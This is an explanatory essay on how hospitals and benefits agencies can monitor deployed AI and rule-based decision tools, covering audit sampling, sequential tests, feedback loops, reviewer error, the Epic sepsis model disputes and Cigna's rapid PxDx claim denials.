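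As in the search for suspect labels, experts who read only the disagreements miss any errors that the software and the radiologist share. Suppose 50 patients have a collapsed lung. The software and the radiologists both catch 35, the software alone catches 3, the radiologists alone catch 7, and both miss 5. The audit would count only 45 cases and put the software's detection rate at 38 out of 45, or 84%. The true rate is 38 out of 50, or 76%. The gap may widen after launch, because a radiologist who has seen the software's answer may repeat its mistakes. A department could estimate the gap by having experts reread some of the images on which the two agreed, without showing them either answer.

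The college also offers a simpler audit in which staff review only the X-rays that the software flagged. This shows how many of the flags were correct but not how many collapsed lungs the software missed.

A department can treat a change in the disagreement rate as a warning, even without knowing which side is right. In the college's hypothetical example, the rate for pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. The department reviews the affected cases and monitors all pneumothorax detections more closely until it understands the cause. The college also mentions temporarily suspending the tool as a possible response. It leaves the thresholds to local governance meetings and the division of responsibilities to local protocols, so it may be unclear who can switch the tool off unless the department writes this down.

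The college also describes a real case from breast screening in which an AI tool began to flag nearly 50% of studies for recall, three times its earlier rate, after a routine software upgrade to a mammography system. The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, and the AI tool was very sensitive to both. A new threshold returned the recall rate to normal while the tool still caught most cancers. Staff noticed the problem from the number of flags alone, long before they could have known which women had cancer.

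Other failures would not appear in any audit of the software's answers. In a hypothetical case in the guidance, a hospital uses AI to move urgent head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A child with bleeding in the skull waits several hours because the tool is not approved for children and doesn't assess the scan. The radiographer who took the scan had noticed the bleeding but assumed the AI would flag it. The department keeps the tool for adults and moves every child's head scan to the top of the list.

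### Stanford's monitoring framework

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Stanford Health Care uses for its own systems. Each system gets a plan that specifies what to measure, when to review the measurements, who must act if they change and what that person should do. The hospital therefore decides how to respond before a problem appears, whereas the Royal College of Radiologists leaves much of this planning to each department.

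The plans cover system integrity, performance and impact. Integrity checks detect crashes, runtime errors and unintended effects of changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT. Performance checks show whether the system remains accurate as medical practice and the incoming data change. Impact checks assess whether clinicians and patients still benefit.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, reports plans for 12 active systems and lists the responsible people by role: engineers for integrity, data scientists and informaticists for performance, and business analysts and business owners for impact. It also reports that a language model that screens inpatients for hospice care did well enough in a review after its pilot that the hospital expanded its use. According to the summary, a model for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects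 the legs, missed some of its targets, so staff changed the workflow and more patients then got a diagnostic work-up. OwnYourAI gives no figures for this improvement, and a vendor's summary is weak evidence for it.

An accurate prediction could be wasted at several points in the workflow. According to Stanford Medicine's *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease*, someone first asks the flagged patient about symptoms. If the patient has any, their primary care doctor gets a notification and can refer them to a vascular clinic, which compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm. If nobody asks about symptoms, the prediction doesn't help the patient, and a panel that reviewed only predictions would miss the problem.

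According to OwnYourAI, Stanford's performance checks often use benchmark cases that people have labeled. These benchmarks are convenient for regular testing but can leave out new kinds of cases, which the British audits of live X-rays are more likely to include. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is costly for hospitals with few resources, and that departments often define success in conflicting ways.

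### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Reviewers can't rely on waiting to see whether each decision turned out well. If the benefits agency waits a year to learn whether refused claimants returned to work, its software will have decided another 240,000 claims. An employer can never observe how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. And a refused claimant who is still unemployed a year later may be unfit for work or may have found no vacancy.

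An earlier outcome can give some warning of a problem. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022), Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest that staff monitoring a model that predicts 30-day survival could watch five-day survival. This works only while the two outcomes stay correlated. If a change in treatment helped more patients survive five days but no more survive 30, the early figures would be misleading.

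Staff can also monitor things that don't depend on outcomes, such as the age of incoming patients or the share of cases that the system flags. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes another such method, which uses a group of models to estimate a tool's uncertainty. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, warn that changes in inputs and outputs are not predictably related to accuracy. The jump in recalls in the breast-screening case did reflect a fault, but a similar jump during an outbreak might mean that more people are ill. Andersen and colleagues reviewed 39 sources on monitoring methods and found only 9 that reported clinical testing or use.

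### Warnings that change the outcome

A useful warning can also look wrong when staff act on it and prevent the deterioration it predicted. Suppose software watches 1,000 patients and flags 100 of them. Without the software, 40 of the flagged patients would have deteriorated, along with 20 of the others. The software is therefore right about 40% of the patients it flags and catches 40 of the 60 deteriorations, or 67%.

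Now suppose doctors act on the warnings and prevent 24 of the 40 deteriorations. Only 16 of the flagged patients then deteriorate, so the warnings appear to be right 16% of the time. The software also appears to catch only 16 of 36 deteriorations, or 44%. Its predictions are as good as before, but a hospital that relied on these figures might switch it off.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how doctors' responses to a model's warnings affect its measured accuracy. They altered a published model's test data as if doctors had treated more of the patients it flagged and sometimes prevented the bad outcome. The model's measured accuracy fell as treatment became more common and more effective, although the model itself did not change. In another simulation, a 16-percentage-point rise in the chance of treatment distorted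 the measured detection rate by about 40% and the share of correct warnings by about 65%.

They also proposed a correction, which requires an estimate of how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented. In the example above, suppose doctors treated 50 of every 1,000 patients before the software arrived and now treat 130. If treatment prevents 30 deteriorations for every 100 patients treated, the 80 extra treatments prevented 24. The hospital can add these back:

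share of correct warnings = (16 + 24) / 100 = 40%

detection rate = (16 + 24) / (36 + 24) ≈ 67%

The figure of 30 per 100 is the weak point, because the hospital has to estimate it by comparing treated and untreated patients, and doctors tend to treat the sicker ones. Statistical adjustment helps only if the records capture every important difference between the groups, which nobody can verify. The correction worked well in simulations but has not yet been shown to work on hospital records, which may omit important differences. It also assumes that the software makes one prediction per patient and influences doctors only through its alerts.

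Ansari and colleagues also discuss simpler remedies. A hospital could withhold the warnings for randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy on those patients, but this becomes hard to defend once the warnings are part of normal care. It could instead track whether fewer patients die, though deaths may fall for unrelated reasons or stay the same because staff ignore accurate warnings.

The feedback can also make a bad prediction look right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers a scarce form of artificial lung support only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient a 9% chance, so the patient goes without the treatment and dies. After enough such deaths, engineers retrain the model on the new records, and it predicts a 0% chance.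 The hospital never learns whether better equipment would have saved these patients. The benefits agency could have the same problem if it retrained its software on its own refusals.

To avoid this, Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or units to use a model or not. Such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. An easier step is to record how often clinicians follow the model's advice. If they usually do, an apparent loss of accuracy may be a sign that the advice is working.

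Expert panels can avoid part of the problem by judging whether a warning was reasonable given the record at the time. If the reviewers do not know what happened next, prevented or missing outcomes cannot affect their verdicts. But the panel measures agreement with expert opinion, which can be wrong, as it was about patients over 80 in Gennatas and colleagues' study.

### The Epic sepsis model

These difficulties all appear in the history of a warning system for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of medical record software, released the first version in 2018. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic had developed it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before Wong, Otles and colleagues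 tested it independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes, and they compared these scores with a definition of sepsis based on federal surveillance criteria, diagnosis codes and signs of organ trouble. Using this definition meant nobody had to read tens of thousands of charts, but the results depended on how well it identified sepsis.

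At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%, yet it raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only about 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

Many of the correct alerts also gave doctors no new information. Of the 843 sepsis cases the model caught, only 183 were patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Counting false alarms, the model flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up.

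The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a more clinical definition of sepsis and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

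Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition of sepsis, but he thought that definition was of little use to hospitals or patients. A panel that chose a definition before seeing any results could have exposed this disagreement much earlier.

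Later work supported the criticism. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes another Michigan study, of 77,000 adults. The model appeared accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, by which time doctors already suspected it. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version.

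Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, with a new design, a clinical definition of sepsis and the option to tune the model on each hospital's records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which ran silently on the same patients. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

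The new version is clearly better, but the figures exclude some of the patients it cannot help. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition within their first hour, before a blood count was available. The model cannot reliably score these patients, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all sepsis cases.

Altered outcomes are also a problem in the new study, but here the alerts may make the model look better than it is. The study counted a patient as having suspected infection only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompted them to do both could help create the diagnosis that researchers then used to confirm the alert. The effect may be small, because the rate of sepsis did not noticeably change after the new version arrived and all four health systems had already used alerts from the old one. But a patient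 with sepsis whom nobody treated would not appear as a missed case, no matter how good the log was. Experts reading a sample of charts might find some of these patients.

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's threshold. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each health system test the model on its own patients. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

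## How many decisions must a panel review?

A panel can find errors only in the decisions it reads. Suppose the benefits agency has expanded its software to make 100,000 decisions a month. One decision in 1,000 is a serious error, such as a refusal that leaves a disabled person without an income, so the software harms about 100 people a month. The panel reads 500 random decisions.

Each decision has a 0.999 chance of being free of serious error. The chance that all 500 are free of it is 0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 61%. More generally, if a share p of decisions is wrong and the panel reads n of them:

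chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

In about three months out of five, then, the panel would report no serious errors while the software harmed 100 people. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the panel must read enough files that (1 − p)^n falls to 5%. Using natural logarithms:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A sample of about 2,995 decisions a month is six times the current one and would cost about $510,000 a month, at the roughly $170 SSA spends on each of its reviews. The required number depends on how rare the errors are and hardly at all on how many decisions the software makes. An agency with a million decisions a month would need about as many reviews, although the same error rate would harm ten times as many people. If 1 decision in 100 were wrong, 299 reviews would be enough. The same arithmetic applies to fixed quotas, such as those Utah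 sets for AI prescribing.

All these figures hold only if reviewers recognise every serious error they read. If they recognise 75% of them, the panel's chance of noticing an error in 500 files falls from 39% to 31%, and it needs to review 3,993 files for a 95% chance.

Finding one error is also not enough to measure the error rate precisely. If the panel finds exactly one serious error in 500 files, the 95% confidence interval for the month's total runs from about 5 to about 1,100 people. The agency would know that it had a problem but not how large it was.

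### What a clean record rules out

When the panel finds no serious errors in a sample of 500 decisions, the agency can still work out how high the error rate might be. It solves (1 − p)^500 = 0.05 to find the error rate p at which only 5% of such samples would contain no errors. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so p is about 3/500, or 0.6%. The general shortcut, called the rule of three, is that after no errors in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. If the system makes 100,000 decisions in a month, a sample with no serious errors is therefore compatible with as many as 600 seriously wrong decisions that month.

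Drug companies have the same problem when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators require them to use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the risk. The 95% confidence level is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes about 4.6, and the benefits agency could rule out only rates above 0.92%.

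*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a finding of none. The same advice applies to the agency, since a panel that only skims the files can easily miss harm.

### Small groups

Now suppose that 2% of claimants have a rare illness. They receive 2,000 decisions a month but account for only about 10 of the 500 files. If all 10 are clean, the upper limit on the group's error rate is 26%, because at that rate the chance of 10 clean files is 0.74^10, or about 5%. (The rule of three would give 30%, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples larger than 30.) The software could be wrong about 520 of these people every month, and the panel's findings would give the agency little reason to suspect it.

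A sample this small can easily miss a high error rate. If the software wrongly decided 10% of the group's claims, the panel would have a 35% chance of finding no errors in its 10 files. The overall error rate would not reveal the problem either, since 200 errors are only 0.2% of 100,000 decisions.

To show that the group's error rate is below 1%, the panel must review 299 files from this group and find no errors. A simple random sample would need about 15,000 decisions to include that many files from the group.

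### Stratified and risk-weighted samples

The agency can solve this by picking more files from the small group. In a stratified sample, it divides its decisions into groups, called strata, and decides how many to draw at random from each. It might take 100 files from claimants with the rare illness and 400 from everyone else. If the panel found no errors in the small group's files, the upper limit on that group's error rate would be 3% instead of 26%. The limit for everyone else would rise only from 0.61% to 0.75%.

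The results need reweighting before they can describe all decisions. Suppose the panel also counts minor errors and finds 8 among the 100 files and 4 among the 400. Dividing 12 by 500 gives 2.4%, which is far too high because the sample contains ten times the small group's normal share. The agency should instead weight each stratum's error rate by its share of all decisions:

estimated error rate = 0.02 × 8% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.14%

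A risk-weighted sample applies the same idea to decisions that look likely to be wrong. Suppose a model flags 5,000 of the month's 100,000 decisions as risky, and these contain 60 of the 100 serious errors. A panel that reads 500 decisions chosen at random from the full 100,000 has a 39% chance of seeing at least one serious error. If it instead reads 400 risky decisions and 100 ordinary ones, the chance rises to 99%.

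However, this design is much worse for estimating the total. Each risky file in the sample represents 5,000/400 = 12.5 decisions, while each ordinary file represents 95,000/100 = 950. If the panel finds 5 errors among the risky files and none among the ordinary ones, the estimated total is 5 × 12.5, or about 63. One error among the ordinary files would raise the estimate to about 1,013. Neither estimate is good, since the true total is 100. Even if the panel finds no errors in the 100 ordinary files, the 95% upper limit for all 95,000 ordinary decisions is about 2,800 errors. The agency therefore needs a separate random sample to measure the error rate.

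Reweighting also requires that every decision had a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the model never selects some kind of claim, no weight can make up for the missing files.

SSA's review of approvals, which uses a model to target likely errors, shows how much selection matters in practice. The totals for fiscal year 2024 allow only rough bounds on the share of all approvals that should have been denials. That share would be 0.8% if the 336,677 approvals outside this review contained no such errors, and 1.6% if they contained them as often as the reviewed approvals did. The true share is probably between these figures, provided that the model does better than chance and the reviewers' corrections are right. SSA uses a separate quality assurance review to measure each state office's accuracy.

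### Reviewing only refusals or only approvals

Some samples exclude one type of error by design. Suppose that 50 of the 100 serious errors are wrongful refusals and 50 are wrongful approvals. A panel that reads only refusals will miss all 50 wrongful approvals, even if it reads every refusal. The hospital audit had the same flaw because it checked only the X-rays the software had flagged.

A one-sided sample can also make a decline in accuracy look like an improvement. Suppose the panel reads only refusals and the supplier makes the software more lenient. Wrongful refusals fall from 50 to 20 a month, but wrongful approvals rise from 50 to 150. The panel would report that errors had fallen by 60%, when the total had risen from 100 to 170. If the panel read only approvals and the software became stricter, the agency could believe its accuracy had improved while it refused more people who qualified.

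According to the *Annual Data for Disability Denial Reviews*, the Social Security Administration (SSA) uses a statistical model to select for review medical denials that match the profile of highly error-prone cases. State offices have to correct the deficiencies that reviewers find, but under SSA's rules these deficiencies do not count against an office's accuracy. This gives state offices less reason to avoid wrongful denials.

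The benefits agency can avoid this by sampling refusals and approvals separately and reporting an error rate for each. A combined rate would treat a wrongful payment and a wrongful refusal that leaves someone without income as equally bad, which few claimants would accept.

### Monthly checks and false alarms

So far, the panel has looked at one month. Over a year, it has more chances to notice a fault but also more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose each month's check has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm in 12 months is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. If the agency also checks ten groups of claimants separately, it should expect about six false alarms a year.

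Adding each month's files to a growing pool and retesting the whole pool doesn't solve the problem. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. An agency that keeps retesting until it sees an alarming result will often get one by chance.

A detector with a badly chosen threshold can raise false alarms much more than 5% of the time. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 daily checks on census data that had not changed. One widely used detector, the population stability index, compares the distribution of incoming data with that of older data. With 50 cases a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days, because small samples vary a lot by chance and the standard threshold doesn't account for this. With 200 cases a day, it averaged 1.6 false alarms in 30 days. Another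 detector almost never raised a false alarm but missed nearly all the changes Singh introduced.

A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks. For 12 checks, the agency would use 0.42% instead of 5% each month. This keeps the yearly rate below 5% but makes real faults harder to detect. Singh's study is not good evidence for this remedy because its detailed counts are the same with and without the correction, although Singh concludes that it greatly reduced false alarms.

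Another option is to act only after two alarms in a row. The Social Security Administration (2025) must give a state office extra support if the office misses its quality standards for two consecutive quarters, while support after a single bad quarter is optional. With a two-alarm rule, the benefits agency's chance of acting on a false alarm in a given year would fall from 46% to less than 3%, but the agency would also respond more slowly to real faults. If a fault set off the alarm in half of all months, the agency would wait an average of six months for two alarms in a row, compared with two months for the first alarm.

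### Sequential tests

Sequential tests let the agency check as often as it likes without raising the overall false-alarm rate. In one such test, the agency keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the agency will tolerate 1 serious error in 1,000 decisions and wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 5 in 1,000. A serious error is five times as likely at the higher rate, so each one multiplies the score by 5. A sound decision is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so each one multiplies the score by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996.

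If the true rate is still 1 in 1,000, the average multiplier is:

0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × (0.995/0.999) = 1

The score therefore does not tend to grow. Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a score ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. The agency can update the score after every file for years and sound the alarm at 20, with a total chance of a false alarm of at most 5%.

Suppose the panel finds two serious errors in the first month's 500 files and three in the second. The score rises to about 3.4 after the first month and about 58 after the second, so the alarm sounds during the second month. If the true rate is 5 in 1,000, the score is more likely than not to reach 20 within two months.

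Strong protection against false alarms can delay the detection of a real decline in performance. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a monitor that could be slow to react for this reason. The benefits agency's score has a similar weakness if the fault starts late. After a normal year with 6 serious errors in 6,000 files, the score would be below one in a million, and it would need roughly nine months at the higher error rate to climb back to 20.

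Engineers can avoid this delay by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, as in a cumulative sum chart, which factories have long used for quality control. The agency then gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms and chooses a threshold that makes them rare on average. This is probably the better choice for software that may run for years before anything goes wrong.

### The tests proposed by Dolin and colleagues

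In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. They want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates.

A change in the data is different from a decline in performance, because a hospital's patients can change without making its software less accurate. To test for a decline, the hospital chooses the largest drop it will tolerate, and the test raises an alarm only if there is good evidence of a larger one. A second test checks whether performance has fallen below a fixed minimum. The hospital needs both tests, because software that was barely acceptable at launch can become unacceptable after a drop small enough to pass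 the first test.

Another test compares the pattern of errors across different kinds of cases. If the benefits software became worse at reading scanned files and better at reading typed ones, its average accuracy might stay the same, but this test could detect the change. Identifying which kind of case the software now handles worse is harder, and Dolin and colleagues list it as an open problem.

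Many of these comparisons can use a permutation test, which makes few assumptions about the shape of the data. Suppose the panel found 10 errors of any kind in 500 decisions at launch and 24 in 500 this month. The agency pools all 1,000 decisions, randomly relabels 500 of them as "launch" and the rest as "this month," and counts the errors in each group. It repeats this 1,000 times. An increase of 14 or more would appear in only about 12 of the relabelings, so chance is a poor explanation for the observed increase.

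The tests still need labels, here expert verdicts on whether each decision was right. Li, Berisha and Dasarathy (2025), in *Advanced Tutorial*, describe a sequential test that selects which cases to label. At the benefits agency, the panel could read a small random batch of decisions, and engineers could train a classifier on its verdicts to predict which other decisions are wrong. The panel would then read the decisions the classifier is most confident about, including both likely errors and likely correct ones. After each verdict, the engineers would update the evidence and the classifier.

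The agency tracks the evidence as a running product that starts at 1. After each verdict, it takes the probability of that verdict based on the overall share of errors so far, divides it by the probability the classifier gave that verdict beforehand, and multiplies the product by the result. Suppose half the verdicts are errors and the classifier gives an 80% probability to each verdict the panel then reaches. Each case multiplies the product by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so after seven cases it is 0.037. Once the product falls to 0.05 or below, the agency can conclude that errors depend on something in the files, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however often it checks.

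Seven cases is optimistic, because a classifier trained on a few rare errors will usually predict less well than this. Li and colleagues show that the advantage over random selection shrinks as the classifier gets worse. *Active Sequential Two-Sample Testing* (2023) reports that the method worked on artificial data, handwritten digits and an Alzheimer's dataset. The results are encouraging, but none of these datasets closely resembles a live benefits system. The agency also cannot estimate its overall error rate from files chosen this way, because most decisions had no chance of selection, so it would still need its random sample.

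### Missing labels and broken assumptions

A hospital manager might object that hospitals don't have the steady supply of labels these tests require. The tests also assume that cases within each period are independent, but patients in the same ward may share doctors, equipment and infections.

Dolin and colleagues accept that labels are often delayed, costly or unavailable. They propose choosing cases more carefully, as described above, and using surrogate labels, such as laboratory results, billing codes or 30-day readmissions in place of 90-day ones. They acknowledge that surrogates can be noisy and can become less reliable over time. Billing codes are especially suspect after the dispute over Epic's sepsis model. Verdicts from another AI model could also help the experts cover more decisions, but the experts would have to check those verdicts too.

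Some researchers try to do without labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* proposes a monitor called D3M, which measures how much a set of predictive models disagree about new cases. Engineers first record the disagreement on many batches of familiar data. If they set the alarm at the level that only 5% of those batches exceed, the paper gives a false-alarm limit of 5% as long as the data stay familiar. The method could help when new kinds of patients arrive. But if the benefits agency changes its rules, the same files will require different answers, and no monitor that receives only the files can detect that.

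Dolin and colleagues reply to the second objection that they assume only that cases are independent within each period, not that conditions stay the same over time. They leave explicit dependence over time to future work. This is a substantial concession, because the correlations they cite against a rival type of monitor can also break their own assumption. They criticise monitors based on a method called conformal prediction for requiring exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. They argue that this requirement is fragile in healthcare, where treatments, sites and time all create correlations.

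Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show how badly a broken assumption can affect a sequential monitor. They ran one on forecasts from five real data streams, including electricity, traffic and weather. With the false alarm rate limited to 5%, at most about 7 of 135 runs should have produced a false alarm, but all 135 produced an alarm. Some of these may have reflected real changes in the data, but the monitor also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data with no change. It worked properly when the scores it received were exchangeable, as the method assumes, raising an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. Each alarm triggered an automatic correction, and in one case the repeated corrections made a forecasting error 12 times larger.

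These were forecasting systems, where each answer overlapped almost completely with the one before. A hospital model that scores the same patient every 15 minutes has much the same problem. The benefits panel is better placed because it draws its files at random from each month's decisions. Neighbouring claims may resemble one another, but random selection still gives a representative sample of that month. The agency loses this protection if it tests every decision in order of arrival or lets a classifier choose the files.

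Han and Qu recommend that anyone who relies on such a guarantee also report how often the monitor raises alarms on data without known faults. The benefits agency could measure this by running the monitor on several past months in which its panel found no change. If the monitor raises alarms in most of them, the agency should fix it before anyone has to act on its warnings.

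## How far can reviewers' verdicts be trusted?

A random sample protects the benefits agency from reading an unrepresentative set of files, but the panel can still misjudge the files it reads. Suppose it reads 1,000 decisions, of which 20 (2%) are wrong. The reviewers have a detection rate of 70% and a false-flag rate of 3%, so they flag 14 of the 20 errors and about 29 of the 980 correct decisions. The agency would see 43 flags, or 4.3% of decisions, and might conclude that its software makes about twice as many errors as it does. Only about a third of the flags are right, and the panel has missed 6 errors.

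### Correcting the count

If the agency knows how often its reviewers err, it can work back to the software's true error rate. The flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

flagged share = true error rate × detection rate + (1 − true error rate) × false-flag rate

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*, wanted to know how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Their correction solves the equation for the true rate:

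true error rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate) = (0.0434 − 0.03) / (0.70 − 0.03) = 2%

The estimate depends heavily on the false-flag rate, because there are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one. If the agency believed that rate was 2% instead of 3%, it would estimate that 3.4% of decisions were wrong. If it believed the rate was 4%, it would estimate 0.5%. A mistake about the detection rate matters much less. Assuming 60% instead of 70% would raise the estimate only to 2.4%.

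Reviewer error also makes the estimate less precise. Perfect reviewers who read 500 files would measure a 2% error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. With these reviewers, the margin is about 2.7 points even after the correction, and the panel would have to read nearly five times as many files to reduce it to 1.2.

One pair of rates may not suit every kind of claim, either. If reviewers wrongly flag 6% of correct decisions about psychiatric illness, they will flag 7.3% of all psychiatric claims. Software that is equally accurate for everyone would then seem to treat psychiatric claimants worse.

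### Disagreement

Many false flags are ordinary differences of opinion. Suppose the rules allow either answer on 6% of claims, and the reviewer and the software each pick one at random. They will differ on 3% of all claims, which is enough to produce the whole false-flag rate in the example.

Senior reviewers disagree too, as the splits between Cecil and Freedman's medical adjudicators showed. The agency can learn more about its own disagreements by giving some files to the same examiner again a few months later, unannounced. If examiners often contradict themselves, clearer instructions or more time might help. If each examiner is consistent but they differ from one another, the rules probably need clarifying.

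### Seeing the system's answer first

Automation bias causes the opposite mistake, in which the reviewer accepts a wrong decision. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

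The researchers made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. Experiments with other designs have found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants interpreted each image before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points (9.6 among students).

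*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more reassuring results from a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and in 12 of those the pathologist's error met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is 10% of the wrong predictions, which is the relevant rate for an audit, and 0.2% of all assisted diagnoses. The 10% may understate how readily the pathologists deferred to the model, since some of them would have been wrong on those cases anyway and had no correct answer to give up.

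These results may differ partly because some of the AI answers were easier to check than others. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The benefits agency therefore can't rely on a detection rate from radiology and has to measure its own.

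### Rare errors and known outcomes

Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

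An examiner who has just accepted 200 decisions in a row is in a similar position to the radiologists at work. So if the agency measures its reviewers' detection rate in a training exercise full of errors, the result will probably be too high. If the measured rate were 88% and the real one 70%, the correction would give an error rate of 1.6% when the true rate was 2%.

Knowing the outcome can also distort a reviewer's verdict. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

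A benefits panel that knows a refused claimant later died will judge the refusal more harshly. But the agency shouldn't ignore outcomes, because a later diagnosis may prove that the claimant was ill all along. The panel can first record whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available, then open the later records and decide separately whether it was correct.

### Haste and the Cigna reviews

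These biases matter little if the reviewer never opens the file. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis). People wrote its rules, so it was not a learned system, but human review served the same purpose as it does for learned systems. The software checked each test or treatment against a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted as grounds for paying. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software sent the claim to a company doctor for denial. Doctors signed these denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit."

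The speed of PxDx made denials cheap for Cigna. A normal medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the insurer had previously found it cheaper to pay many small claims. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to PxDx, it estimated that it would deny another 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It also expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so successful appeals would be a poor measure of how many denials were mistaken.

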